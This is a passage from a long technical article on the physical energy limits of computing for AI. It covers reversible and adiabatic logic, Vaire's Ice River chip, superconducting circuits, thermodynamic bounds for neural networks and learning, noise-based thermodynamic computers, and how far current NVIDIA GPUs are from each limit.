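A chip that performs a trillion operations per joule would use about 100 joules on an answer that takes 10¹⁴ operations, roughly 10²¹ times the energy of the ATP used in one molecular check. The energy needed for another vote therefore depends on the chip's efficiency and the model's size, and both can improve a great deal before any law of thermodynamics becomes a limit.

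An enzyme can benefit from applying the same test twice because random collisions give the molecule a fresh chance to fall off each time. Voting among a language model's answers lacks this advantage because the answers all come from the same weights, even though each involves fresh random choices of words. If those weights encode a false belief, the model can repeat the mistake no matter how much energy goes into further votes. Correcting it takes information from elsewhere, such as a measurement, a program that checks proofs, or a model that learned from different data.

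## Whether reversible computing removes the floor

The Landauer bound and the extra energy needed to erase bits quickly and reliably apply only to steps that lose information. A machine that never erased anything would avoid both. Reversible computing aims to build such a machine from logically reversible steps, in hardware that recovers most of its signal energy. *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* explains that a logically reversible step can still waste energy, but that no law of physics requires it to.

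### Logic that keeps its inputs

An ordinary AND gate loses information because it discards its inputs. The Toffoli gate keeps them. It takes three bits, a, b and c, passes a and b through unchanged, and flips c if a and b are both 1. When c starts at 0, it ends up holding a AND b.

| Input (a, b, c) | Output |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

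All four outputs differ, so each corresponds to only one input. When c starts at 1, the gate computes NAND, which is enough to build any logic circuit. Applying the gate twice restores the original bits, so the gate also avoids the energy penalty that Riechers and colleagues derived for time-symmetric driving.

The drawback is that leftover bits accumulate, because each Toffoli gate needs a fresh 0 and leaves behind a bit that may be of no further use. An 8-bit multiplier that used 320 such gates would fill 320 bits to produce a 16-bit answer. A chip doing 10¹⁵ of these multiplications a second would fill about 40 petabytes of memory every second, and erasing the leftovers would make the Landauer bound apply again. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), Landauer saw this problem and concluded that reversible computing was a dead end.

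Charles Bennett, his colleague at IBM, found the way out in 1973.

1. The machine runs the calculation forwards with reversible gates, which leaves the answer and a lot of scratch work.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory. Copying onto known 0s loses nothing.
3. It runs the first stage backwards. Each gate undoes its own work, and the scratch bits return to 0, ready for reuse.

The machine now holds only the input and the answer. The calculation takes twice as many steps, and the memory must be large enough to hold all the scratch work at once.

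### What a neural network would have to keep

Many neural networks follow each layer of multiplications with a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with 0. A signed 8-bit number runs from −128 to 127, and ReLU maps 129 of those 256 values to 0. If all the values are equally likely, ReLU loses an average of 3.5 bits per number. A reversible machine therefore has to write each layer's output into new memory and keep the previous layer's numbers until it can uncompute them.

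A network with 64 layers could keep the output of every layer until the end and then work backwards. In 1989 Bennett published a method that saves memory but repeats some of the work. The machine could run eight layers, keep the eighth output, and undo the seven outputs before it. After doing this for all eight blocks of layers, it would undo the first seven blocks in the same way. It could also split the network in half repeatedly.

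| Method | Layer outputs held at once | Layers run, forwards or backwards | Work compared with a single pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every layer | 64 | 127 | 2.0 times |
| Eight blocks of eight | 15 | 225 | 3.5 times |
| Repeated halving | 7 | 729 | 11.4 times |

Designers could also choose layers that are reversible. For example, a layer could split its numbers into two halves and add some function of the first half to the second. The machine can undo this by calculating the function again and subtracting it, even if the function uses ReLU. It would still have to uncompute the scratch work inside each layer, but it could overwrite each layer's output with the next layer's.

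### Charging a wire slowly

A conventional circuit loses CV² each time it charges a wire of capacitance C to a voltage V and drains it again, half of it during charging. Better transistors do not reduce this loss, because it does not depend on their resistance.

Adiabatic circuits raise the supply voltage gradually instead, over a time t. The loss from moving a charge Q slowly through a resistance R is Q²R/t, and here Q is CV, which gives

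(RC/t) CV².

This holds when t is much longer than RC. The supply then lowers its voltage just as gradually and takes the charge back.

Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives typical values for an older generation of chips: a capacitance of 1.7 femtofarads, 1.1 volts, and a resistance of 10,000 ohms. The time constant RC is then 17 picoseconds. Sudden charging loses 1,030 attojoules (aJ, 10⁻¹⁸ joules). Ramping the voltage loses much less, but transistors leak current throughout, so a very slow ramp also wastes energy. The table assumes a leakage of 0.1 nanowatts.

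| Ramp time | Charging loss (aJ) | Leakage (aJ) | Total (aJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 35 | 0.1 | 35 |
| 10 nanoseconds | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 19 nanoseconds | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 100 nanoseconds | 0.35 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 microsecond | 0.035 | 100 | 100 |

The total loss is lowest with a ramp of about 19 nanoseconds, when the two losses are equal. This minimum is about 275 times less than the loss from sudden charging, but still 1,300 times the Landauer bound. Cutting the leakage to a hundredth would make the best ramp ten times slower and the minimum ten times lower. With no leakage, a ramp of 12 microseconds would reduce the loss to the Landauer bound, and slower ramps would reduce it further. A real circuit also leaks while it holds a value, which raises the minimum somewhat.

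The example also shows why adiabatic circuits need reversible logic, even though the Landauer bound is much smaller than their signal energy. The supply can recover charge only along a conducting path, and Thornton points out that such a path exists only if the circuit uncomputes the bit. Otherwise the circuit dumps the charge and loses about CV², or 2,060 aJ. This equals the loss from 550 ramps at the best speed, so erasing one bit for every 550 ramps would double the circuit's energy use.

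Slow charging also works on long wires, which matters for Cannell's claim that wires must lose 10 to 100 fJ per bit per millimetre. A millimetre of the wire in Byrnes's example loses about 11 fJ when charged suddenly to 0.5 volts. If the total resistance is 1,000 ohms, raising the voltage steadily over 10 nanoseconds would lose about 0.2 fJ. The signal would take about a hundred times as long as in Byrnes's example, but it would lose far less energy than Cannell's minimum.

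### Many slow circuits instead of a few fast ones

Slowing a conventional chip does not reduce the switching energy per operation, so a fixed power budget allows a fixed number of operations per second, however many chips share the work. With adiabatic circuits, halving the speed halves the energy per operation and cuts the power of each circuit to a quarter. A hundred times as many circuits, each running at a tenth of the speed, therefore produce the same heat and perform ten times as many operations per second. Within a fixed power budget, the number of operations per second grows as the square root of the number of circuits, until leakage becomes the main energy loss.

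This also helps large computers, which have less surface for shedding heat for their volume. Doubling every dimension lets a conventional machine do four times as much work, while an adiabatic one can do about 5.7 times as much. Hannah Earley worked out how heat relates to speed in reversible computers in *Engines of Parsimony*, and later co-founded a company, Vaire Computing, to build them. Quanta Magazine reports that AI is the most promising application, because AI calculations divide easily among many processors.

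The extra hardware is a serious drawback. If a circuit needs four 19-nanosecond ramps per operation, it would take about 230 copies to match the throughput of one circuit with a 3 GHz clock. With one-nanosecond ramps, it would take only 12 copies and still cut energy use by a factor of 29. Extra copies do not reduce delay. Twenty gates in a row take about 380 nanoseconds with the slower ramps, whereas a conventional chip can often fit them into a single 0.33-nanosecond clock cycle.

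Cost sets a stricter limit. Halving the speed at the same total throughput halves the energy bill but doubles the number of chips. That saves money only if powering the original chips over their lifetime costs more than twice as much as buying them. AI companies now generally spend more on chips than on electricity, so for most of them the change would be worthwhile only if they could not get enough power or cooling.

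### The power supply problem

An adiabatic chip saves energy only if its power supply can recover the charge and reuse it. The power supply usually does this with a resonator, a circuit in which energy moves back and forth between a coil and the chip's wires. The coil's resistance limits the saving for the whole system. If the logic loses only 1/275 of the energy on each cycle but the resonator loses a tenth, the overall saving is less than tenfold.

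This seems to have stopped earlier projects. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic CMOS test chips. Many worked as expected, but none led to a commercial product. DeBenedictis calculated that ordinary coils built into a representative 100-watt chip would limit the saving to a factor of 6 or 13, depending on their shape, even if nothing else lost any energy.

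His proposed remedy is a superconducting coil that stores energy in the motion of its electrons rather than in a magnetic field, so it takes up less space. In his simulation, the system recycled 29/30 of the energy on each cycle, after accounting for losses in the logic and in the resistors that steady the resonator. This figure excludes the energy needed for refrigeration. Nobody has built the system. One or two layers of these coils should be enough for the chips that control quantum computers, which already run cold. A leading AI chip such as NVIDIA's B200 would need hundreds of layers.

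### Vaire's test chip

The best measurements on ordinary silicon come from Vaire, a London company where Michael Frank is now senior scientist. Its first test chip, Ice River, puts reversible logic and a resonator on the same piece of silicon. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Frank says it is the first chip to combine the two, and that neither saves a meaningful amount of energy without the other.

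Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* measures success by a recovery factor, the energy used by the logic divided by the energy lost per cycle. A conventional chip has a factor of 1, and a factor of 2 means the chip recovers half the energy. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, based on an EE Times report, gives factors of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 MHz. A factor of 1.41 saves 29% of the energy, which matches the Science News figure.

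The result fell short of the company's hopes. Vaire had told Kahn (2025) that initial tests showed its technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations. Simulations had also predicted a factor of 2.

| Result | Evidence | Energy saving | Is the power supply included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice River, capacitor array | Measured | 1.77 times | Yes, the on-chip resonator |
| Ice River, adder | Measured | 1.41 times | Yes, the on-chip resonator |
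| Superconducting coils (DeBenedictis) | Simulated | About 30 times | Yes, but not refrigeration |
| 19-nanosecond ramp, worked example | Calculated | 275 times | No |

The baseline in the Ice River tests was a driver that switches the voltage abruptly. A buyer would want to compare the chip with the best conventional adder, which might be smaller and faster. Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had put most of its effort into the resonator and left the logic simple and unoptimized. Vaire's second chip is supposed to be competitive in performance, power and area, but the news on the company's website up to September 2026 included no results from that chip.

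A preliminary 2023 analysis by Frank's earlier research group at Sandia National Laboratories found that fully adiabatic switching could make the basic circuits up to nearly 400 times more efficient, assuming standard leakage. This is a theoretical maximum, not a measurement of a working chip with its power supply. Going from 1.41 to 400 would require much better resonators as well as better logic. FirstPrinciples cites estimates of up to 4,000 times and says Vaire plans to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still has a challenge ahead.

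### Superconducting circuits

Superconducting circuits have come much closer to the Landauer bound, because their wires have no resistance to steady currents. One type, the adiabatic quantum flux parametron, stores a bit as the direction of a current in a loop and changes it by gradually reshaping the energy barrier between the two directions. *Ballistic reversible gates matched to bit storage* (2018) cites an experiment in which one such cell used 10⁻²⁰ joules per switch with a 5 GHz clock, or about 180 kT at the cell's temperature of 4 K. In simulations, the energy lost per switch falls in proportion to the clock speed, as it does in a ramped wire, and a better design loses less than the Landauer bound.

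*Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit* (2025) reports an experiment that went below the limit. The result does not violate the second law, because a shift register only moves bits along a row and erases none of them. Moving data is also much simpler than general computing, although engineers have demonstrated a reversible superconducting gate with three inputs.

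The energy measured in a cold cell excludes the energy used by the refrigerator. An ideal refrigerator would need about 74 joules of work to move each joule of heat from 4 K to a room at 300 K. This raises the energy of the 5 GHz cell to about 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per switch, or 260 times the Landauer bound at room temperature. That ideal figure is still about 270 times lower than the final CMOS signal energy on the industry roadmap, though real refrigerators use several times more energy. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, puts the energy of a superconducting memory bit at about five times the bound, but refrigeration reduces that bit's advantage too.

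### Overheads, tools and the bits that must go

Reversible circuits are also bigger than conventional ones. Most adiabatic designs carry each signal on a pair of wires, one with the bit and one with its opposite, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. They also need two, four or eight separate ramped clocks. Some designs use fewer transistors but lose a fixed amount of energy per cycle, which Thornton puts at about a tenth of CV², even when the clock is slowed.

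Lukac, Dueck and colleagues (2017) argue more broadly, in *Building a Completely Reversible Computer*, that a reversible computer would still use energy to load its inputs, read its outputs, carry signals between gates and run its controls. A real machine would lose energy at each of these points, but inputs and outputs are a small part of a long calculation. A 500-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens contains at most about 8,300 bits, while a large model might perform 10¹⁴ operations to produce it. Signals and controls matter much more because they pass through the whole machine. A resonator can recover some of their energy, so the size of the loss depends on engineering.

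A lack of people and software has also held the field back. *Adiabatic CMOS* (Hänninen, Snider and Lent, 2014) listed the shortage of automated design tools as one of the main burdens. Twelve years later, Thornton still found no tool that converts an ordinary circuit into an adiabatic one with energy as the main goal, so he built one. Its energy figures exclude the generator that produces the ramped clocks. Funding was scarce too. Reviewers told Frank that industry should pay for his research, but companies did not understand it, and he left the field for a while to open an internet café.

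Supporters can reply that this neglect makes past failure weak evidence about what is possible. Companies had little reason to invest in a harder technology while conventional chips were improving exponentially. But DeBenedictis accepts part of the criticism, and describes the field as stuck in a loop in which each new project raises money for a test chip that reaches the same milestone as the last. A larger chip that beat a good conventional design, with its power supply included, would be much better evidence than more chips of the same kind, which would not answer the sceptics.

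### Whether any minimum remains

Nobody has found a positive minimum energy for a reversible operation. DeBenedictis states that reversible gates such as the Toffoli gate have no fundamental lower bound on energy use, and *Beyond Moore's technologies* (2017), a review of superconducting electronics, states the same for any process that is both logically and physically reversible. In the idealized billiard-ball computer, for example, frictionless balls represent bits and their collisions perform the logic without losing energy.

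Real balls would drift off course, and correcting such errors is the most plausible source of an unavoidable loss. Levitin and Toffoli, in *Thermodynamic cost of reversible computing*, argue that a reversible computer must correct every error that noise introduces, and that this takes energy. By Reilly and Lloyd's formula, one error in 10¹⁷ operations adds about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ kT per operation, less than a thousand-trillionth of the Landauer bound. Rarer errors would reduce the loss further, so noise does not set one minimum for every machine.

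The lack of a known minimum does not prove that engineers can get the loss as close to zero as they like, because somebody may yet find a bound, such as one that depends on speed. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (Frank and Shukla, 2021) treats the fundamental limits of reversible machines as an open question and studies them using the quantum theory of systems out of equilibrium.

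As things stand, the Landauer bound limits how many bits a machine can erase per joule, about 3.5 × 10²⁰ at 300 K, but not how many operations it can perform. Any claim of a final limit on operations per joule therefore needs another assumption, such as a minimum speed or a particular kind of circuit. In Thornton's example, the charging loss multiplied by the ramp time is always 3.5 × 10⁻²⁶ joule-seconds, so the loss has a definite minimum at any given speed. But that figure depends on the resistance, capacitance and voltage of one kind of transistor, and a better device would lower it.

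The measurements so far support Cannell's expectation that reversible computers will arrive after AGI. The best complete system on ordinary silicon saves 29% of the energy on an adder, far short of the factor of half a million in Yudkowsky's estimate.

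## Energy floors for whole learning and inference tasks

The minimum energy for a whole task depends on how many bits the machine has to erase to do it. Counting the gates in a current chip doesn't give that number, because another machine might do the same task with far fewer erasures. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026), which derives upper and lower bounds for fixed logic circuits, calls the theoretical understanding of such energy requirements "rather limited". Physicists have nevertheless calculated minimums for some simple machine-learning tasks.

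### Running a neural network

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and then applies an activation function such as ReLU, which zeroes negative values. In *Thermodynamic bounds on energy use in Deep Neural Networks*, Tkachenko (2025) worked out the minimum energy for both steps, the weighted sum and the activation, in analog machines, which represent numbers with physical signals such as light or voltages.

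The multiplication and addition in learning and inference have no minimum energy use. For example, when light passes through an uneven material that scatters it without absorbing any, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Noise limits how much information the light carries, but a machine could in principle recover all of the light's energy.

ReLU does have a minimum if each artificial neuron works as a switch that a positive signal turns on. The machine must turn the switch off again before the next input, and this erases a bit. If ν neurons each switch on with probability p, the resets release at least

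−kTν [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

Resetting the switches of 1,000 neurons takes at least 693 kT when half of them switch on, and 325 kT when a tenth do, because a switch that is usually off holds less entropy. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights but only 1,000 switches to reset.

Tkachenko applied this to Llama 65B, a language model with 65 billion weights.

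| Llama 65B | Joules per token |
|---|---|
| Present GPUs | 4 |
| Digital machine at the Landauer bound | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Analog machine that resets its neurons | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Analog machine that changes very slowly | 0 |

The digital figure looks too high. At Tkachenko's figure of 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per 16-bit operation, two operations per weight would take about 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ joules. The analog figure of 10⁻¹⁴ joules is enough to erase about 3.5 million bits.

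The zero in the last row is for a machine without switches. Each neuron behaves like a spring that pulls its value towards the one given by the activation function. When the input changes slowly, the network moves to the new answer without producing any entropy. Nothing needs to be reset because the network doesn't switch between stable states. Thermal noise still blurs each value, and stiffer springs reduce the blur by storing more energy, which the machine can recover. The machine is slow because the input must change over a much longer time than the neurons take to settle.

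These minimums are much less reliable for a language model than for the simple network in the derivation. An 8-bit digital ReLU loses 3.5 bits on average, but Tkachenko counts at most one bit per neuron by assuming that the machine can recover the energy of every signal it blocks. The formula also omits attention, which Llama uses and which multiplies activations by one another instead of by fixed weights.

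The same reasoning gives a minimum of only 3 nanowatts for a network with as many neurons as the brain. This assumes that 10¹¹ neurons each switch ten times a second, so the machine has to erase about 10¹² bits per second. Tkachenko doubts that such a network would match a real brain. But the estimate shows how much the choice of machine matters in the dispute between Yudkowsky and Cannell, who put the minimum for a conventional brain-like machine at 0.2 to 2 watts.

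### Telling two classes apart

Tkachenko's minimum does not depend on how often the network is right. In *Thermodynamics of Classifiers*, Hasegawa (2026) derived limits that depend on accuracy for a device that sorts objects into two classes. The device jumps at random among a set of states, and the object's class sets the jump rates. A receptor on a cell works roughly like this when it distinguishes a harmful molecule from a harmless one. After a fixed time, an observer guesses the class from the device's state.

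One limit depends on how active the device is. Let N be the number of jumps that the device would make at its starting rates, added up over the two classes. The average error is then at least

½ [1 − √(1 − e^(−N))].

With no jumps the error is one half, the same as guessing. It is at least 10% when N is 1 and at least 0.17% when N is 5. An error rate of one in 10¹⁷ requires an N of about 38. This bound limits speed more than energy use, because a jump need not dissipate any energy.

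Another limit depends on Σ, the entropy produced, again added up over both classes. If entropy builds up at a steady rate, Hasegawa's formula simplifies to an error of at least

½ [1 − sin √(Σ/2k)].

With an entropy production of 1k, the error can be no lower than about 17%. From about 5k upward, the formula allows zero error and so no longer sets a limit. If all of that 5k left as heat at room temperature, the heat would be about 5 kT, roughly a ten-thousandth of the energy of the final CMOS signal on the industry roadmap.

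Both results assume that the jump rates stay constant, that each jump depends only on the present state, that the device starts in the same state for either class, and that the classes are equally common. The activity limit also holds if the observer uses the device's whole history, but Hasegawa could not extend the entropy limit to that case. Under these assumptions the limits are very general, which makes them weak. They are the same for distinguishing cats from dogs as for distinguishing a blank page from a black one, so they do not indicate how much energy a hard problem needs.

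### Learning from data

A physical network could also learn without a digital computer. In Tkachenko's spring model, the trainer holds the inputs and outputs at the values in each example, which strains the network, and the weights slowly shift to relieve the strain. This reproduces gradient descent, the standard training method, which nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Thermal noise disturbs the weights, but it does little harm until it rivals the randomness that the varying examples already cause. Keeping it below that level takes at least about

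2NDkT

for N weights and D training examples. For a trillion weights and ten trillion tokens, this is about 80,000 joules, or 23 watt-hours. It is an estimate for one kind of machine, and another way of learning might need less.

A digital machine that erased 16 bits per operation at the Landauer bound would need about 100 kT per weight per token, some fifty times as much as the physical network. By these figures, it would still use less energy overall if each token used less than a fiftieth of the model's weights, because it has to work only on the weights in use, whereas noise acts on all the weights of the physical network all the time.

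In *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026) studied a much smaller task, fitting a straight line through the origin to n data points. Their machine loads the points, computes the slope and erases everything else. The minimum energy this requires is kT ln 2 times the difference between the entropy of the data and the entropy of the slope.

That requires knowing the entropy of a stored number. D'Ambrosia and colleagues show that a value drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, stored as a floating-point number with p bits of precision, holds about p + 2.46 bits of entropy, however wide the curve is. The standard 32-bit format has p = 24, so such a number holds about 26.5 bits. Each data point consists of two numbers, x and y. Because x helps to predict y, the pair holds less entropy than the two numbers counted separately. If the trend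 has four times the variance of the noise, the reduction is 1.2 bits, leaving 51.8 bits per point. Erasing a million points then takes at least 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules. The slope holds at most 32 bits, so it hardly affects the total.

Precision accounts for about 90% of this minimum, and storing the numbers with p = 11 instead of 24 would roughly halve it. Gradient descent has the same minimum for every point it loads, so the figure is mostly the energy of erasing the data. It leaves out intermediate results, which would raise it for any machine that erases them. It also assumes that the machine cannot clear its inputs reversibly. If the original data survived elsewhere, a machine could in principle use them to reversibly clear its working copy, and this minimum would disappear.

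### Which supplies to count

In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Koichi Takahashi and Yusuke Hayashi derive a limit on how much a machine can learn per joule. They measure learning as the number of bits of information that the machine's memory gains about an unknown feature of its environment, such as the rule that generates the data. The derivation has three steps.

1. The machine learns about the environment only through data, so it cannot gain more bits about the environment than about the data.
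2. Under a theorem from stochastic thermodynamics, the bits it gains about the data are at most (ΔS + Q/T)/(k ln 2), where Q is the heat released and ΔS is the change in the memory's own entropy.
3. A machine that reuses its memory returns it to the same entropy after each round, so ΔS averages zero. The gain is then at most Q/(kT ln 2), which at 300 K is the same 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule that limits erasure.

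The third step fails if the machine keeps receiving blank memory. Suppose a register of n bits starts as all zeros, and the environment contains n unknown bits. The machine flips each register bit whose counterpart in the environment is 1. The register now holds a perfect copy of the environment's bits, so the machine has learned all n. This step is logically reversible, so it can release arbitrarily little heat if done slowly enough. The number of bits learned per joule then has no upper limit.

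The missing energy was used to clear the register. If its n bits were random beforehand, setting them to zero took at least n kT ln 2, and including this energy restores the limit. Any claim that a computer beats the Landauer bound therefore needs to account for the energy used to prepare everything the computer was supplied with, including noise, cooling and control signals.

Takahashi and Hayashi also work through an example with two real language models, the 410-million-weight and 1-billion-weight versions of Pythia. The larger model encodes a test text in 2.98 bits per token and the smaller in 3.44, a saving of 4.5 × 10⁸ bits over a billion tokens. Training the larger model took an estimated 4.4 × 10⁹ joules more, so the saving is about 0.1 bits per extra joule.

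The two figures measure different things, so their ratio of 3.5 × 10²¹ is a poor measure of how far training is from the physical limit on efficiency. The saving grows with the length of the test text, and the same two models would have given 100 bits per joule on a trillion tokens. The Pythia figure is still useful for comparing models on the same test.

### Computers that use thermal noise

Unlike a conventional chip, a thermodynamic computer works at energies near kT and uses thermal noise to calculate. The operator sets how the computer's energy depends on its variables, such as the voltages in small circuits, which then fluctuate at random but spend more time at values where the energy is low. The simplest example is a weight on a spring of stiffness K, whose position fluctuates with variance kT/K. Measuring the fluctuations over time gives 1/K without a division. If many such weights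 pull on one another with strengths given by a matrix, the correlations between their positions give the inverse of the matrix.

Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, analysed how energy, time and accuracy constrain one another in such a machine. The operator first changes the landscape from a simple starting shape to the one that encodes the problem, and then records the positions and averages them. Changing the landscape faster dissipates more energy, and recording for a shorter time gives a less accurate average. Together these give

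Wτ(1 − Q) ≥ C,

where W is the dissipated work, τ is the total time and Q is the share of that time spent recording. Q also measures quality, because it equals the smallest squared error possible in time τ divided by the actual squared error. The constant C depends on the temperature, the friction and the Wasserstein distance between the starting and final distributions. Raising Q from 0.9 to 0.99 in the same total time reduces the squared error by only 9%, but leaves a tenth as long for changing the landscape, so the minimum dissipation rises tenfold.

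To reach the limit exactly, the operator would have to know the answer in advance. The positions must follow the shortest path from their starting distribution to their final one, and the operator can steer them along it only by knowing where it ends. In matrix inversion, the final distribution encodes the inverse matrix.

Rolandi and colleagues therefore tried schedules that use only the matrix to be inverted. Switching the landscape abruptly dissipates a fixed amount of energy, however long the operator then waits. Changing it at a steady rate works much better and, when done slowly, gives about twice the minimum value of the product. A well-chosen curved schedule came even closer to the minimum. In these numerical tests on small random matrices, mostly 10 by 10, not knowing the answer added little to the energy. Two of the researchers work at Normal Computing, which develops thermodynamic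 hardware.

### Simulated digit classifiers

Stephen Whitelam of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory applied the idea to recognizing handwritten digits in *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (Whitelam, 2025). He simulated a machine with 74 fluctuating units, ten of which represent the possible digits. He trained it to imitate a small neural network by adjusting the couplings between units until noise was likely to carry them to the same values as the network's neurons. An observer reads the answer at a set time, before the machine reaches equilibrium.

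The machine identified an average of 92.0% of the test digits over ten runs, compared with 97.3% for the neural network. Whitelam then estimated how much energy a physical version would use.

| Energy per digit | kT |
|---|---|
| Setting the 784 pixels | 10³ to 10⁵ |
| Supplying the couplings | 0 to 10⁵ |
| Heat released while running | 10⁴ |
| Neural network on digital hardware | 5 × 10¹² |

The thermodynamic machine needs about 10⁵ kT in total, a projected energy advantage over digital hardware of more than a factor of 10⁷. This comparison assumes that digital hardware uses one picojoule for each of the network's 26,432 multiplications.

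The estimate leaves out the electronics that would turn an image file into 784 physical signals and the ten outputs back into data. If each conversion took one picojoule, the same as a multiplication, and the digital machine used as much for its inputs and outputs, the advantage would fall to a factor of about 34. Real converters might use more or less. But the machine processing the physical signals uses so little energy that the equipment around it would account for almost all of the total, as the laser did in the bead experiment.

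*The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer* (Whitelam, 2026) removes the doubt about accuracy. A simulated machine with the same number of units identified 97.25% of the digits from a single run each, and would have identified 97.70% without noise. Whitelam compared the machine's running time with the minimum set by the Wasserstein distance between the starting and final distributions and by the entropy produced. Switching on the image and the couplings gradually, instead of all at once, returned much of the energy to the source and barely changed the accuracy. At the best rate, the efficiency was at least 61% of the maximum.

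That limit applies to moving these 74 units between two particular distributions, not to recognizing a digit in general. The result shows that this design wastes little energy in making that move, but a different design might recognize digits with less movement and use far less energy.

The machine can also run eight times as fast with the same accuracy if every force is made eight times as strong and noise is added to match. It then releases eight times the heat per computation and uses 64 times the power. Experimenters have demonstrated this method with one particle in an optical trap.

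### What exists in hardware

Thermodynamic computers might suit diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) points out that the equation for this process also describes a particle drifting through an energy landscape, so a device with the right landscape would produce an image without any arithmetic. *Thermodynamic Performance Limits for Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2025) links how well such a model fits its data to rates of entropy change, which would be physical rates on thermodynamic hardware rather than just mathematical quantities, as they are on a GPU.

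The best-known energy figure comes from a team at the company Extropic, led by Andraž Jelinčič, which projected a 10,000-fold energy saving on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. The team based this projection on an analysis of a proposed system and did not measure the saving on a complete machine, although *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference* cites it as something the hardware achieved. The design is also hard to scale beyond simple distributions, because distant units need to influence one another.

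Chao, Tu and colleagues (2026) built a prototype on a reconfigurable digital chip, described in *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling*. The prototype found the factors of 4,891 (67 and 73) in 96 microseconds on average, about 33,000 times faster than a standard formulation running in software. Most of that gain came from a better formulation of the problem, which was about 3,000 times faster even on an ordinary processor, and the chip added a further factor of 11. The chip's random numbers come from a digital circuit, and the paper leaves physical noise sources to future work. The results are timings, so they don't show whether thermal noise would save energy. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) also describes probabilistic computers that run on reconfigurable chips, and the magnetic devices that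 would supply physical noise are still projections.

The case for very low energy use therefore rests on theory and simulation, and on tasks far smaller than those of current AI. Whitelam found that a purely linear version of his machine already gets 90.5% of the digits right. His first machine had 63,143 adjustable parameters, about a millionth as many as a large language model. Its successor connects every unit to every other, which takes 2,701 connections for 74 units but would take 500 billion for a million. Long connections already account for much of the energy used by conventional chips, and a thermodynamic computer with a million units would need to avoid most of them.

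## How far present hardware sits from each limit

Almost all AI runs on ordinary digital chips, and estimates of how far those chips are from "the limit" range from a factor of 50 to hundreds of millions. The estimates differ mostly because they divide the same energy use by different minimums.

NVIDIA's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs up to 990 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second while drawing 700 watts. That is 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, or 0.71 picojoules per operation.

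### One chip, three gaps

Each operation on an H100 uses about 250 million times the Landauer bound for erasing one bit. This ratio is hard to interpret because it compares a whole multiplication or addition with the erasure of a single bit.

A fairer comparison uses the Landauer minimum for a whole operation. Tkachenko's figure of 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules for 16-bit arithmetic is roughly the energy needed to erase one 16-bit number, and the H100 uses 14 million times as much. He calls this a naive application of the principle, and the result depends heavily on which bits the machine erases. An ordinary 16-bit multiplier might have about 1,280 gates that each lose 1.2 bits, which would raise the minimum to 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules and reduce the ratio to about 160,000. For a reversible machine the minimum is zero, so the ratio is undefined.

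The H100 is closest to the limit of its own technology, CMOS. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that CMOS chips could reach about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency.

The table repeats the three comparisons for other NVIDIA chips and precisions. The L40 and H100 date from 2022. NVIDIA announced the B200, which it rates at 1,000 watts, in 2024. All the figures are peak speeds for dense arithmetic, in which the chip skips no zeros. The Landauer estimate per operation is proportional to the number of bits, while the CMOS minimum is proportional to the square of that number, as Ho and colleagues assume.

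| Chip and precision | Operations per joule | Multiple of the Landauer bound, one bit | Multiple of the Landauer estimate per operation | Multiple of the median CMOS minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L40, 32-bit | 3.0 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 billion | 33 million | 240 |
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 250 million | 14 million | 210 |
| H100, 8-bit | 2.8 × 10¹² | 120 million | 14 million | 420 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2.3 × 10¹² | 150 million | 9 million | 130 |
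| B200, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹² | 77 million | 9 million | 260 |
| B200, 4-bit | 9.0 × 10¹² | 39 million | 9 million | 520 |

Running the same B200 at 4 bits instead of 16 puts it four times closer to the single-bit bound and four times further from the CMOS minimum. A figure for how far hardware is from its limit therefore means little without both the limit and the precision.

### What a chip achieves in use

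The table uses peak speeds, which chips rarely sustain. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) puts typical speeds at 20% to 70% of peak for training AI models and 5% to 20% for common supercomputing work. The chip also accounts for only part of the electricity used. NVIDIA rates its eight-GPU H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per GPU, which includes power for processors, memory, fans and network cards. The building uses more electricity for cooling and power conversion.

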